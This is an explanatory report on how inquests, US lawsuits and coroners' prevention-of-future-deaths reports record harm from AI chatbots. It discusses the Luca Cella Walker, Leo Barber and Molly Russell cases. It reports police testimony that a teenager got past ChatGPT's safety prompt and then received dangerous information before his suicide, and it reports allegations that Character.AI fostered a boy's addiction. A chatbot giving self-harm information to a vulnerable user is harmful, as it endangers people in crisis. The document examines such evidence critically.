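# Coroners' inquests, lawsuits and court records as evidence of harm from AI chatbots

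## How a death becomes a legal record

An AI chatbot is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI for homework, advice and company, and some users have died, or have harmed other people, after long exchanges with them. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether the chatbot played any part, because the conversations are stored on a company's servers and on the phone of someone who may be dead. The fullest public account therefore tends to come from a court, usually through a coroner's inquest in England and Wales or a family's civil lawsuit against the company in the United States.

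A coroner, the judicial officer who investigates deaths, has to establish how a person died but may not decide who is legally to blame. A civil court can decide who is liable, but most cases end before it does. Records from both inquests and lawsuits contain a mix of proved and unproved statements, often written in the same flat style.

Researchers also use incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms that editors compile mostly from news stories and submissions. No law requires anyone to report harms to these databases, and nobody gives evidence on oath for an entry.

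### The inquest in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a coroner investigates a death that appears violent or unnatural, or whose cause is unknown. Unless the coroner discontinues or suspends the investigation, it ends in an inquest, a public fact-finding hearing that must establish who died, and when, where and how. *Conclusions*, a chapter of the Chief Coroner's handbook for coroners, explains that "how" ordinarily means "by what means". The answer can cover how the death came about as well as its medical cause. If the death engages the state's duties under the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, as a death in prison may, the question becomes "by what means and in what circumstances".

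The coroner chooses the witnesses and decides where the inquiry stops. The coroner must call enough witnesses for a sufficient inquiry, but the higher courts are reluctant to prescribe a procedure beyond that, according to the Chief Coroner's *Witnesses* (2025). One coroner's judgment therefore has a good deal of influence on whether an inquest examines a dead person's chatbot conversations or hears from the company that runs the chatbot.

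At the hearing, witnesses give evidence on oath or affirmation. Under *The Coroners (Inquests) Rules 2013*, the coroner normally questions each witness first, followed by any "interested person" who asks to, and then the witness's own lawyer. Interested persons include close family and others with a recognised stake in the death. A witness may refuse to answer a question that tends to incriminate them. The coroner can accept a written statement without calling its author if, for example, nobody is likely to dispute it. Some inquests rely on documents alone, as the Chief Coroner's *Documentary inquests and inquests in writing* sets out.

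Unlike a trial, an inquest has no sides and nobody has a case to prove, so no one may make a speech to the coroner or jury about the facts. In the script provided by the Chief Coroner's *The Inquest Hearing*, the coroner tells everyone present that no person or organisation is on trial. The coroner therefore does much of the testing of the evidence, helped by any questions the family thinks to ask. If a company takes no part, it does not question the witnesses who criticise it.

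After the evidence, a coroner sitting without a jury announces findings of fact, giving reasons where the evidence conflicted. The coroner uses those findings to answer "how" the person died and then to reach a conclusion, which may be a word or two, such as "accident" or "suicide", or a short narrative. The answers go on a five-part form, the Record of Inquest, which members of the public can normally inspect. The form is meant to be brief, and a sentence or two is often enough. A chatbot can therefore be discussed for an hour in evidence, or for a paragraph of the coroner's spoken findings, without being mentioned on the form. British newspapers usually distinguish evidence from findings by using "the inquest heard" for testimony or a document that was read out, and "the coroner found" for a decision.

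That decision is made on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the fact is more likely than not. The standard for suicide was once disputed, but in 2020, in a case about the death of James Maughan, the UK Supreme Court held by a majority that the balance of probabilities applies to every short-form conclusion, including suicide. A coroner who records suicide has decided that the person probably did the fatal act deliberately and probably intended to die. The same standard applies when deciding whether something else contributed to the death.

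Under section 10 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, coroners and juries may not word their answers so that they appear to decide any question of civil liability, or of criminal liability on the part of a named person. But "findings of fact, however robustly stated, are not prohibited," according to the Chief Coroner. Coroners should use neutral language in an ordinary inquest. In one that engages the right to life, they may write "inadequate" or "serious failure", but should still avoid "negligence" and "carelessness". A coroner could therefore find that a chatbot sent a particular reply, and that the reply contributed to a death, without deciding whether the chatbot's maker had broken any law.

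A coroner must also send a prevention-of-future-deaths report if the investigation raises a concern that circumstances will continue to put other lives at risk and the coroner thinks someone should act. The report goes to a person or body with the power to act, who then has 56 days to describe what they have done or will do, or to explain why they propose no action.

The threshold of concern for a report to prevent future deaths is relatively low, and the Chief Coroner's *Reports to prevent future deaths (PFDs)* states that the concern need not have played any part in the death under investigation. The coroner identifies the concern but may not prescribe the remedy. After sending the report, the coroner cannot withdraw it, even on learning that it rested on a misunderstanding, and cannot pursue a missing or vague reply. The Chief Coroner can publish the names of those who fail to reply, as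 the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* notes, and publishes most reports and responses in a searchable collection. A report addressed to an AI company is good evidence that a coroner saw a risk to life the company might reduce, but one has to look at the inquest's findings to see whether its chatbot helped to cause the death.

### Medical examiners in the United States

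American practice gives a reader much less information. Depending on the place, a medical examiner or a coroner certifies the medical cause of an unexplained death and assigns it a "manner". The Los Angeles County Medical Examiner's *DMEC Fact Sheet* (2023) lists the usual five: accident, homicide, natural, suicide and undetermined. Homicide here means that one person's action directly caused another's death, so the list has no category for software's role in a death. The classification serves vital statistics and public health and "does not imply a legal or judicial conclusion", according to the *manner of death* entry in a forensic glossary on the website of NIST, the US standards agency.

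In the United States, the office that certifies a death relies on the body and what it knows of the circumstances at the time. It rarely examines a product, so the word "suicide" on a certificate is not evidence for or against a chatbot's involvement. The word also differs slightly in meaning from the English conclusion of suicide. The Los Angeles definition includes a self-inflicted injury with intent to cause self-harm, while an English coroner must find that the person intended to die. An American family that wants someone to examine the chatbot itself will usually have to sue.

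### The civil suit in the United States

The stages below describe the process in federal courts. State courts may use different steps and document names, according to the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process*.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, says how the defendant caused it and asks the court for relief, usually money or an order to stop doing something (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). The plaintiff's lawyers write the complaint and choose what to include. Once it is filed, anyone can normally read it through PACER, the federal courts' online record system. At that point, nobody outside the plaintiff's side has tested its claims.

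The defendant company responds to the complaint with a formal document called the answer, generally due within 21 days of receiving the complaint. In it, the company admits or denies the allegations and sets out its defences. The answer is also one party's account, no better tested than the complaint. Admissions are the exception, because a fact that both sides accept is no longer in dispute.

Before answering the complaint, the company can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case. It may argue that the court has no power over it, or that the law offers no remedy even if every fact in the complaint is true. To rule on the second argument, the judge must assume that the alleged facts are true and ask whether they would make a plausible legal claim. The judge hears no witnesses and does not decide any disputed facts about the death.

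Readers most often go wrong at this stage because it ends in a judge's order that includes a narrative of events. One example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia had sued Google and the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The order's background section states, "Within only a couple months, Sewell became addicted to the app." That sentence is Garcia's allegation, though it looks like a judicial finding. The court had stated a few pages earlier that her allegations "are taken as true for the purposes of this Order". The same narrative dates the boy's last messages to February 2025, when his mother's lawsuit was already under way; the year should be 2024. The court granted the motions to dismiss in part and denied them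 in part. The claims that survived were ones the law might recognise if Garcia could prove the facts.

Proof begins with discovery, when each side can compel the other to produce documents and give testimony. In depositions, lawyers question witnesses under oath while a court reporter takes down every word. This is the first time someone with an opposing interest can press a company's engineer or a dead user's parent on the details. But no judge is present, and no one rules on who is telling the truth. According to a U.S. Courts guide for reporters, journalists have no right to attend depositions, and exchanging material in discovery does not by itself make it part of the trial record.

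Press reports often confuse two kinds of secrecy, protective orders and sealing. A protective order limits who may see the material that the parties exchange in discovery, and some orders restrict a document to the lawyers alone. Reagan (2012) notes in *Confidential Discovery*, a Federal Judicial Center pocket guide, that courts issue these orders when a party shows good cause, and that experience shows they "grease the wheels of discovery" because a company hands over its files more readily if they will not be made public. Sealing keeps a document filed with the court out of public view. The test for sealing is usually much stricter, because courts start from a presumption that the public may see judicial records, according to U.S. Courts' *Caselaw Study of Discovery Protective Orders*. An internal email about a chatbot's safety tests may therefore stay private until a lawyer attaches it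 to a motion, and then become public unless a judge agrees to seal it. The request to seal generally appears on the public docket.

After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours that side. Any remaining claims go to a jury, or to a judge alone if the parties give up their right to a jury. Witnesses testify in open court and are cross-examined, and the plaintiff has to show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible for the harm. This standard, called "preponderance of the evidence", is close to the one coroners use, though coroners are not allowed to decide liability. A jury can find a company liable without ruling on every allegation in the complaint.

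The overwhelming majority of federal civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement. The terms of a settlement can stay confidential, as can everything from discovery. The federal judiciary's guide is inconsistent about whether the public record shows that a case has settled. According to one U.S. Courts page it usually does, and according to another it often does not. A settlement contains no finding by a judge or jury about what happened, and payment alone does not prove the allegations true or false.

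### Four grades of statement

Statements in these records fall into four grades: allegation, document, sworn testimony and finding. A careful writer would have to word the same claim differently at each grade. An example, about an invented man, is "The chatbot told Daniel not to ring his sister."

| Grade | The sentence at that grade | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Daniel's family alleges that the chatbot told him not to ring his sister. | One party's word, through its lawyers |
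| Document | In a log on file with the court, the chatbot's message to Daniel at 11.40 p.m. reads: "Maybe leave the call to your sister for now." | A record from the time, though the parties may still dispute whether it is genuine or complete |
| Sworn testimony | An engineer at the company testified that the log was complete and that the chatbot had advised Daniel against ringing his sister. | A witness on oath, open to questions from others |
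| Finding | The coroner found that the chatbot had told Daniel not to ring his sister. | The decision of a coroner, judge or jury after weighing the evidence |

The grades measure how much a statement has been tested, not how likely it is to be true. A log from the night itself may be better evidence than a relative's honest memory two years later, even if the relative gives it under oath. The wording also changes, because the lawyers interpreted the message "Maybe leave the call for now" as the stronger "told him not to ring". Establishing that the advice contributed to Daniel's death would require a separate finding from the one in the last row.

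A statement does not become stronger evidence when someone with more authority repeats it. An allegation repeated in a judge's order on a motion to dismiss is still an allegation, and a company's denial in a press release is also an allegation.

### The conversation log

A chatbot's conversation log records word for word what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, with times and any safety flags. Investigators of a death usually have to reconstruct what people said to the dead person from the memories of those who said it, and few witnesses could give as much detail about the person's last weeks.

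Yet the public almost never sees a whole chat log. In the Florida case, the exchanges in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida are examples that the plaintiff "specifically highlights in her Amended Complaint". Sewell was also playing characters, and the court explained in footnotes that two of the names in the extracts were his personas. Someone who read those lines in a news story without the footnotes could easily misjudge what kind of conversation it was.

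Under *The Coroners (Inquests) Rules 2013*, a coroner must admit any document that the deceased made if its contents are relevant, but may direct that only parts of the written evidence be read aloud at the inquest. The user's messages in a chatbot log easily fit that description, but the chatbot's replies fit it less well, and the coroner may need another way to admit them. The coroner must first obtain the log. Since April 2024, a coroner investigating a child's death has been able to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, which must then require a regulated platform to provide information about what the child saw and wrote. Since September 2025, Ofcom has also had to order the platform to preserve the data, according to a 2026 Government Events presentation, *What Can Be Learnt from Coroners' Inquests and 'Prevention of Future Deaths'*.

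In a lawsuit, the opposing sides choose which parts of the chatbot conversations to quote. The family's lawyers quote passages that make the chatbot look dangerous, while the company's lawyers can quote passages in which it urged the user to seek help. Both sets of quotations may be accurate, and a protective order may keep the rest of the conversations from the public.

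## The inquest into the death of Luca Cella Walker

Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Yateley in Hampshire, died on 4 May 2025. Police found on his phone an exchange with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from a few hours before his death. An officer described the exchange at the inquest, held at Winchester Coroner's Court on 31 March 2026. The senior coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, recorded a conclusion of suicide and said he was concerned about the influence of AI chatbots.

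Neither the conversation nor a transcript of the hearing is public. Most readers know the case through the Guardian's report, which has been reposted elsewhere, for example as Patient Safety Learning's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT*, or through digests of other press coverage, such as Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a machine-written summary of five bullet points. The accounts agree on the outline of the case, but they are short and omit much of what a reader would need to judge the chatbot's part in it.

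### The police evidence

Detective Sergeant Garry Knight of British Transport Police gave the evidence about ChatGPT. According to Particle.news, forensic work on the phone showed that at around 12.30 a.m. Luca had asked the chatbot about ending his life. Knight told the hearing that ChatGPT had a safety prompt urging users to seek help, that a user could evade it, and that Luca had then received dangerous information in the exchange.

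This testimony was sworn, but the public cannot read the document it describes. Press reports quote a few of Luca's words to ChatGPT, but nobody outside the case can see how the conversation began, how long it lasted or how often the chatbot urged him to get help. It is also unclear from the summaries whether Luca had discussed suicide with ChatGPT on earlier nights.

Knight's evidence also went beyond the content of the messages. He could tell the court from the phone what Luca and ChatGPT had written to each other, but a single conversation is weak evidence of whether users in general could evade the safety prompt in May 2025, since a chatbot may answer the same message differently on another occasion. An OpenAI engineer with access to test results could have helped the coroner with that question, but Particle.news mentions no witness from the company.

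OpenAI's records may have contained more than the phone did. If the company's systems had flagged the conversation as dangerous, the flag would probably have been on its servers. Because Luca was under 18, the coroner could have asked Ofcom to obtain information from a regulated platform, though it is unclear whether ChatGPT counted as one. The press accounts describe evidence from the phone and do not mention a request to Ofcom. The rule requiring Ofcom to order platforms to preserve a dead child's data took effect four months after Luca died.

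### What the coroner decided

To record suicide, Wilkinson had to be satisfied that Luca intended to take his own life. Investigators had recovered 14 farewell messages to family and friends, which are strong evidence of that intention. Luca's question to ChatGPT about suicide, typed a few hours before his death, is also evidence of it, whatever the chatbot replied.

The coroner could therefore reach his conclusion without deciding whether ChatGPT's replies had made any difference. He could also have found that they contributed to the death, but Particle.news reports no such finding. The OECD's *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless states that the AI's failure "directly contributed to his death".

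Luca's parents told the coroner that they had been unaware of any problem with his mental health. The court also heard that, according to his friends, Luca had described Lord Wandsworth College, the private school he had recently left, as a place where one had to "bully or be bullied". The Guardian's report introduces him as a private school pupil but later says he was studying at the Sixth Form College Farnborough when he died. The friends were repeating Luca's description of the school, so their evidence would need support from other witnesses before anyone could treat it as a fact about the college.

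Wilkinson noted that the death of an earlier student had affected Luca. This is the only one of these circumstances that Particle.news attributes to the coroner himself. The word "noted" could mean that he made a formal finding of fact or that he simply remarked on the evidence, and a reader would need his exact words to know which.

Particle.news reports that OpenAI responded by saying it was updating ChatGPT to detect distress better and direct users to support. This was a public statement, not evidence given on oath. In Particle.news's summary, OpenAI neither confirms nor disputes Knight's account of what ChatGPT had told Luca.

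### A concern without a traceable report

Press accounts differ slightly on what Wilkinson said about his powers. The Guardian reported that he felt unable to act on his concern about AI, while Particle.news reported that he said he could not mandate changes. The difference matters because a coroner who cannot mandate changes can still write a prevention-of-future-deaths report.

The Chief Coroner's guidance chapter *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) explains that coroners could choose whether to write a prevention of future deaths (PFD) report until the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 made it a duty. The Chief Coroner's *PFD Report Template* (2026), issued the month after the hearing, gives coroners about 250 words to set out their concern and explain why the recipient is responsible for acting on it.

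The press reports do not give Wilkinson's reasoning, and his remark could mean several things. He may have meant only that he could not compel OpenAI to act, and written to the company anyway. He may have thought that the conditions for a report were not met, for instance because OpenAI was already making changes and he saw nothing more that it should do. Or he may have doubted that a coroner's letter would have any effect on a technology used worldwide, although that doubt would not remove the duty to report.

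A lack of possible recipients is a less likely explanation, because coroners send these reports to both technology companies and the government. Gritt (2025) sent the report *Leo Barber* to Google. In April 2026, about three weeks after the Winchester hearing, the East Sussex coroner Laura Bradford addressed a report on another death to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

No report about Luca can be found under his name in the official collection. He does not appear in the Chief Coroner's online list, *Prevention of Future Death Reports*, among the entries published between 29 April and 25 June 2026 or among ten entries published on 12 November. This makes it less likely that Wilkinson wrote a report, but it is far from proof, because those entries total only 30 reports and the reference numbers for 2026 had reached 447 by November.

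Publication can also be slow. On 12 November, the Chief Coroner published two reports that an East London coroner had dated 26 March, five days before Luca's inquest. Another report in the same batch is dated May 2023, so either it took three and a half years to publish or the date is a typing error. A report on Luca's death could similarly have taken months to appear. The Chief Coroner also commits to publishing reports only "in most cases".

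A search by name can miss a report. The Chief Coroner redacted the dead person's name from one June entry, leaving only a reference number to identify the case. Another June entry misspells the recipient's name as "Unilver Plc", and a November entry spells the same woman's surname in two ways. Luca's name appears as "Luca Cella Walker" in the Guardian's report and "Luca Walker" in the Particle.news summary. Searching for the coroner's name, the coroner's area and OpenAI as well would make any report on his death easier to find.

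Prevention reports are therefore an unreliable way to count the deaths in which a chatbot came up, although they are official, free and searchable, and researchers already compile them in the Preventable Deaths Tracker. On the evidence available, such a count would leave out the Winchester inquest, even though a police officer gave evidence there about a ChatGPT conversation and the coroner voiced concern about chatbots. It could also include deaths to which a chatbot did not contribute, because the Chief Coroner's *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report* (2022) says that a reported risk need not have contributed to the death. The reports show only when coroners wrote to someone about a risk, and no official list gives the number of inquests that heard chatbot evidence.

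### Chatbot evidence at another inquest

ChatGPT messages served a different purpose at the Bolton inquest into the death of Charlotte Leader, 23. Police found her body in her flat on 6 August 2025, after her housing provider could not get in for a utility inspection. According to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*, the pathologist could not determine the cause of death, and the condition of her remains suggested she had died about a year earlier.

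The last recorded activity on her phone was an exchange with ChatGPT on 30 July 2024, which helped to date her death and fitted the July 2024 dates on food in her fridge. Detectives found no evidence of drugs and no indication that she had intended to take her own life. The assistant coroner, Stephen Teasdale, recorded an open conclusion, meaning the evidence was not enough to establish how she had died. Since the cause of death was unknown, he could hardly have decided whether a chatbot contributed to it.

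The messages were also evidence of how isolated she was. Particle.news' *Inquest Returns Open Verdict in Case of 23-Year-Old Found Mummified* reports police evidence that the only messages on her phone were with ChatGPT. The other summary adds that she had been asking the chatbot for help. This could mean a plea from someone in danger or a request for everyday advice. Readers can't tell which without seeing the messages, so it would be a mistake to cite the case as one in which a chatbot ignored a dying woman.

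In both cases the police examined the phone and told the coroner what was on it, and the press summaries mention no evidence from OpenAI. If OpenAI gave none, this may not have mattered much at Charlotte's inquest, because the date of her last message was useful whatever ChatGPT had replied. It would have mattered more at Luca's inquest, because the police were also describing how a safeguard worked.

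Technology companies do sometimes appear in proceedings about inquests. Warby and Williams (2026), in *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire*, considered Ellen Roome's application to re-open the inquest into the death of her 14-year-old son, Jools Sweeney, in April 2022. TikTok was a defendant and had a barrister at the High Court hearing, while the coroner neither appeared nor was represented. The case concerned social media, not a chatbot. Roome had also brought the litigation herself, so TikTok's presence does not show that a platform will send a witness to an ordinary inquest. UK Inquest Law Blog's *The modern Inquest* treats the ruling as a sign that coroners will have to adapt, because crucial evidence may now be on platforms that few people thought relevant to an inquest a few years ago.

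### Press reports as the record of an inquest

Reporters have to condense an inquest hearing into a few hundred words, and later writers shorten their reports further. The headline on the Guardian's report of Luca's inquest ends with "inquest told", which correctly shows that the article reports evidence. The headline on the Particle.news summary begins "Inquest Says", so a reader could easily mistake Knight's testimony for the coroner's decision.

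The number of web pages about a hearing is a poor guide to how well the facts were checked. Patient Safety Learning's page repeats the Guardian's text, so it cannot corroborate the Guardian's report. The Particle.news summary adds details, including the 14 farewell messages and the friends' evidence, but takes them from other press reports. If a reporter misheard Knight on a technical point, every later account would repeat the mistake, and there is no public transcript to check it against.

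A researcher could ask the Winchester court for the Record of Inquest. It should confirm the conclusion of suicide and give the coroner's brief answer on how Luca died, but it may not mention ChatGPT.

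## Coroners' reports to prevent future deaths: the Leo Barber case

A prevention-of-future-deaths report can give a coroner's findings about online material in much more detail than a newspaper usually does. One of the most detailed concerns Leo Barber, who died on 28 November 2023, aged 16. Leo had used a suicide discussion website rather than a chatbot, but his coroner had to answer questions that a chatbot case would also raise, including what he had read, whether it had affected him and how to obtain records from an American company.

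### The finding on contribution

Leo's mental health deteriorated severely in the summer and autumn of 2023, and crisis services were caring for him while he lived at home. Edmund Gritt, an assistant coroner for South London, recorded a conclusion of suicide when the inquest ended on 18 September 2025. He also stated on the Record of Inquest that Leo's use of an online forum had contributed to his suicide.

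Gritt set out the findings behind that sentence in the report he sent to Google on 9 October. Leo opened an account on the forum on 26 August 2023. He already seemed to be suicidal, and none of the posts in evidence directly urged him to act. But the coroner thought that someone so vulnerable could find "collective approval" there for ending his life. Leo posted on the forum five days before he died, and the replies did not discourage the decision itself.

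The coroner thought that one reply "could very well" have provoked Leo, though this depended on how he read an abbreviation. He was more confident about the forum as a whole, concluding that it "probably" reinforced Leo's decision and so contributed to causing his death. Only this second conclusion meets the balance of probabilities, so the coroner did not find that a particular reply had pushed Leo towards suicide.

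He also found that Leo had read other material on the forum, but he had no evidence of what it was. A coroner with a complete chatbot log would know what the chatbot had told the user.

### What worried the coroner

A prevention report describes the circumstances of the death in one numbered part and the coroner's concerns about the future in another. One of Gritt's concerns was that vulnerable people, including children in crisis, could still reach such material. Leo had registered with a Gmail address and used an Android phone, which is presumably why the report went to Google.

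The coroner's other concern was access to evidence. The police could investigate Leo's online activity only because his parents gave them what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without these, the coroner wrote, his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". He had tried to obtain Leo's data from Google through Ofcom, but Google had provided nothing.

He reasoned that inquests collectively help to prevent deaths, so an obstacle to them leaves people in danger. The law allows a concern this indirect. Under guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026), a concern need not involve a risk of death in circumstances like those of the person who died. The failed data request came after Leo's death and cannot have contributed to it, but a researcher who counted every concern as a cause would wrongly record it as one.

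### Google's reply

Google (2025) replied on 3 December, a day before the deadline, in a letter from its legal department. The letter was not sworn evidence. In it, Google described how Search handles queries about suicide, such as by showing helplines and filtering results for users it knows to be children. Google also pointed out that the coroner had not suggested that Leo found the forum through Search, and that the forum alone decides who can open an account. Google did not announce any new safety measures or discuss Android in the letter.

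On the missing data, Google explained that an American company, Google LLC, controls its UK users' data. The US Stored Communications Act prohibits Google LLC from producing stored content except in limited circumstances, and the company did not think any of these applied. It had told Ofcom that it could not comply with a formal notice "if one had been issued". This suggests Ofcom asked about the data but never issued a notice, in which case Google did not defy a formal order. The coroner expressed no view on the conflict between British and American law.

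Google listed other ways to obtain a dead user's data. Police can request it for criminal investigations through agreements between the UK and the US. Relatives, or whoever administers the estate, can apply for a US court order using a template Google supplies. Users can also name someone in advance to receive parts of their account data. None of these helps a coroner acting alone, because an inquest is not a criminal investigation and the other routes depend on the family or estate administrator applying, or on the user having named someone before dying.

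The charity Molly Rose Foundation (2025) asked the government to extend a proposed duty of candour to technology companies, arguing that this would improve the evidence available to coroners. It cited a refusal by Google on the same jurisdictional ground. The foundation is a campaigning body, but its description of Google's position matches the company's own.

### The earlier inquest into Molly Russell's death

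The charity is named after Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from Harrow who died in November 2017. Her inquest took place in September 2022, before coroners could seek a child's data through Ofcom, and her family had spent years pressing the platforms for hers. Instagram's owner, Meta, eventually disclosed records of about 16,300 posts that Molly had saved, liked or shared on the app in her last six months. About 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. Executives from Meta and Pinterest gave evidence in person.

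The coroner concluded that Molly had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, and did not record her death as suicide. He found that the content had contributed to her death in a "more than minimal" way. He then sent a prevention report to the government and several platforms.

Both coroners found that online material had contributed to a death. Molly's coroner had the company's records and could question its staff about what the platform had shown her, whereas Leo's had evidence from his parents and from a police investigation that depended on his passwords. With a dead user's password, investigators might be able to read saved chatbot conversations, but they probably could not see the company's safety flags or any conversation the user had deleted.

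### Whether the newer data powers cover chatbots

Gritt tried to use section 101 of the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets Ofcom require a service to disclose what content a child came across, how it reached them (including through algorithms) and what they did with it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the duty to preserve a child's records while the coroner investigates, but this would not have removed Google's objection to handing them over.

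Both powers apply only to children's deaths. A coroner investigating the death of an adult, such as Charlotte Leader in Bolton, has to rely on the police, the family or a general power to demand documents, which a company abroad might not accept.

The powers also cover only services that the Online Safety Act regulates, which include some chatbots. The Act mainly covers search services and services on which users can come across one another's content. Ofcom explained in an open letter of November 2024 that these include sites where users can make chatbots for others to talk to, and AI tools that search several websites or databases. Character.AI fits the first description, and ChatGPT appears to fit the second when it searches the web. A chatbot that only answers one person, without searching, fits neither description.

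In early 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the Act's rules on illegal content. Those rules would not by themselves give a coroner access to conversations, so access would depend on the wording of any change. Like Google, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI are American companies, and they could raise the same objection.

### How many inquests lead to a report

Coroners issued 654 prevention reports in 2025 and recorded 39,118 inquest conclusions, according to *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026). That is about one report for every 60 conclusions, a rough ratio because one inquest can lead to more than one report and a report may go out in a different year from the conclusion. *Coroners statistics 2021*, the first edition to count the reports, gives 440. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the number rose from 569 in 2023 to 713 in 2024, before the fall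 in 2025.

Much of what a prevention report contains depends on the individual coroner. Nobody audits the reports or checks their quality, according to *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, which analysed 219 of them. Of those, 37 per cent gave neither an age nor a date of birth, so it could be hard to count how many concerned children.

Practice also varies by area. In 2025, coroners opened inquests into 12 per cent of the deaths reported to them in Inner West London and 47 per cent in Manchester South. Manchester South is also among the areas that write the most prevention reports about mental health deaths. Differences in population and local services explain some of this variation. A suspected suicide should lead to an inquest anywhere, but in a chatbot case it is less certain that the coroner will look into the person's online activity.

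Merry Varney, a solicitor quoted in Leigh Day's *Bereaved families and survivors call for public inquiry* (2025), said that some families had faced a coroner who refused to consider the role of online activity, including activity on suicide forums. Varney represents seven families who want a public inquiry, and she did not say how often coroners refuse. Coroners also rely heavily on written evidence. Of the 39,118 inquests that ended in 2025, they dealt with 6,448 entirely in writing and accepted some written evidence in place of oral evidence at another 18,048, though witnesses may still have appeared at the latter.

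### Replies within 56 days

Published figures on missing replies differ widely. The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project at King's College London, found that 1,495 reports, or 28 per cent of the total, had received no reply and another 741 had received only partial replies, according to Patient Safety Learning's summary of a January 2025 article in The Times. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists only three reports with replies missing among those due in the six months to mid-June 2026.

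The official list leaves out late replies, because the Chief Coroner removes an entry once a reply arrives. It also depends on coroners' offices confirming that they have received no reply. The Tracker's figures cover about 12 years and may count a reply as missing if it never appeared online. Neither source gives the share of recipients who met the 56-day deadline.

An older study of reports on deaths involving blood-thinning drugs, *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants*, did measure whether replies arrived on time. NHS bodies had answered 38 per cent of their 118 reports on time and 13 per cent late, and the rest were overdue. Private companies received only four reports and answered one, a sample far too small to predict how an AI company would respond.

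Google has met the deadline at least twice. *Chloe Macdermott* (Rogers, 2023), a report on the death of a 43-year-old woman, raised concerns with Google, Ofcom and others about a forum that the coroner said encouraged suicide. Google (2024) replied on the last of the 56 days. The question-and-answer site Quora is still on the official list of missing replies for a report dated May 2024. The list also includes a report that Christopher Wilkinson, the coroner at Luca Cella Walker's inquest, sent to the University of Southampton in January 2024. He had therefore issued a report of this kind before he spoke about AI.

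A prompt reply may still contain little of substance. The review *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* summarises a 2023 study by Baker and colleagues of 210 replies to reports about mental health deaths. Recurring themes in the replies were generic answers, references to existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and attempts to shift blame to other organisations. Google also relied mainly on existing policies in its letter about Leo, although it fairly pointed out that the forum controls its own membership.

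The Tracker's founder, the epidemiologist Georgia Richards, has found the same concerns recurring in report after report. King's College London's *Coroners' advice to prevent future maternal deaths ignored* describes her team's study of 29 reports from 2013 to 2023. A national reporting system, MBRRACE-UK, also publishes a maternal death rate, so researchers can see what small share of maternal deaths the coroners' reports cover. There is no equivalent register of chatbot-related deaths.

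### Publication and search

Reports are published late partly because of the rules. Under the Chief Coroner's 2026 policy, coroners wait until the 56 days have passed, then send the report and any replies for publication together. Publication also stopped for a time in 2022 while the judiciary moved to a new website, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Coroners* (2022). The government intended to put the missing reports online when the new site opened.

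The Chief Coroner may also decline to publish a reply that challenges a coroner's decision. If an AI company disputed a finding about its chatbot, the public might see only the coroner's account. Anyone can ask the coroner's office for the original reply, but the coroner decides whether to release it.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's search page, *Prevention of Future Deaths*, offers 17 types of report, including "Suicide", "Child Death" and "Product related deaths", but none for AI or for online harm generally. *Five recommendations to prevent future deaths* (Richards, 2024), submitted as evidence to Parliament, includes the categorisation of deaths among the changes needed. According to the Judiciary's *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports*, the Chief Coroner has instead stopped categorising new reports because users can now search the full text and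 because analysing themes is not a coroner's job.

The old categories were unreliable. In *Automating thematic review of prevention of future deaths reports*, Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI language model to search all 4,730 reports published between July 2013 and November 2023 for those about suicides of people aged 18 or under. The model found 62 such reports for January 2015 to November 2023, whereas the Office for National Statistics had earlier found 37 by filtering on the website's categories and reading the results. About 70 per cent of all reports had no category.

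Three psychiatrists, who did not know the model's answers, read the 73 reports it had selected across the whole period and 73 drawn at random from those it had rejected. Their agreed judgements matched the model's for 97 per cent of these reports. That is strong evidence that most of its selections were right, but weaker evidence that it missed no cases, because the random sample covered under 2 per cent of the rejected reports. If the model had missed 20 cases, the sample would probably have contained none of them.

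The model recorded a concern about internet content and controls in only four of the 73 reports. Researchers find more online concerns when they look for them specifically. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) lists 40 reports that raise concerns about suicide forums or a dangerous product associated with them. According to Leigh Day, the foundation's analysis found that coroners had raised these matters with three government departments at least 65 times since 2019. Warnings about chatbots could build up in a similar way under "Suicide" or "Other" before anyone noticed.

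Full-text search also misses some reports. The site has put the full text of reports on web pages only since January 2023, and Osian and colleagues note that many are available only as scanned images. The published reports on both Leo and Chloe Macdermott leave out the forum's name, so a search for that name would miss them. A company's name may still appear in the list of recipients even if the product's name does not, so it is worth searching for both.

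### Searching for reports that name a chatbot

Four web searches and one news search found no prevention report that names a chatbot or AI as a concern. The searches combined "ChatGPT", "OpenAI", "AI chatbot" and "artificial intelligence" with "coroner" or "prevention of future deaths". They did not use the judiciary site's own search tool, and a general search engine may not index every report. A proper count would need that tool or a copy of the whole collection, as well as searches for other chatbot names and spellings such as "Chat GPT".

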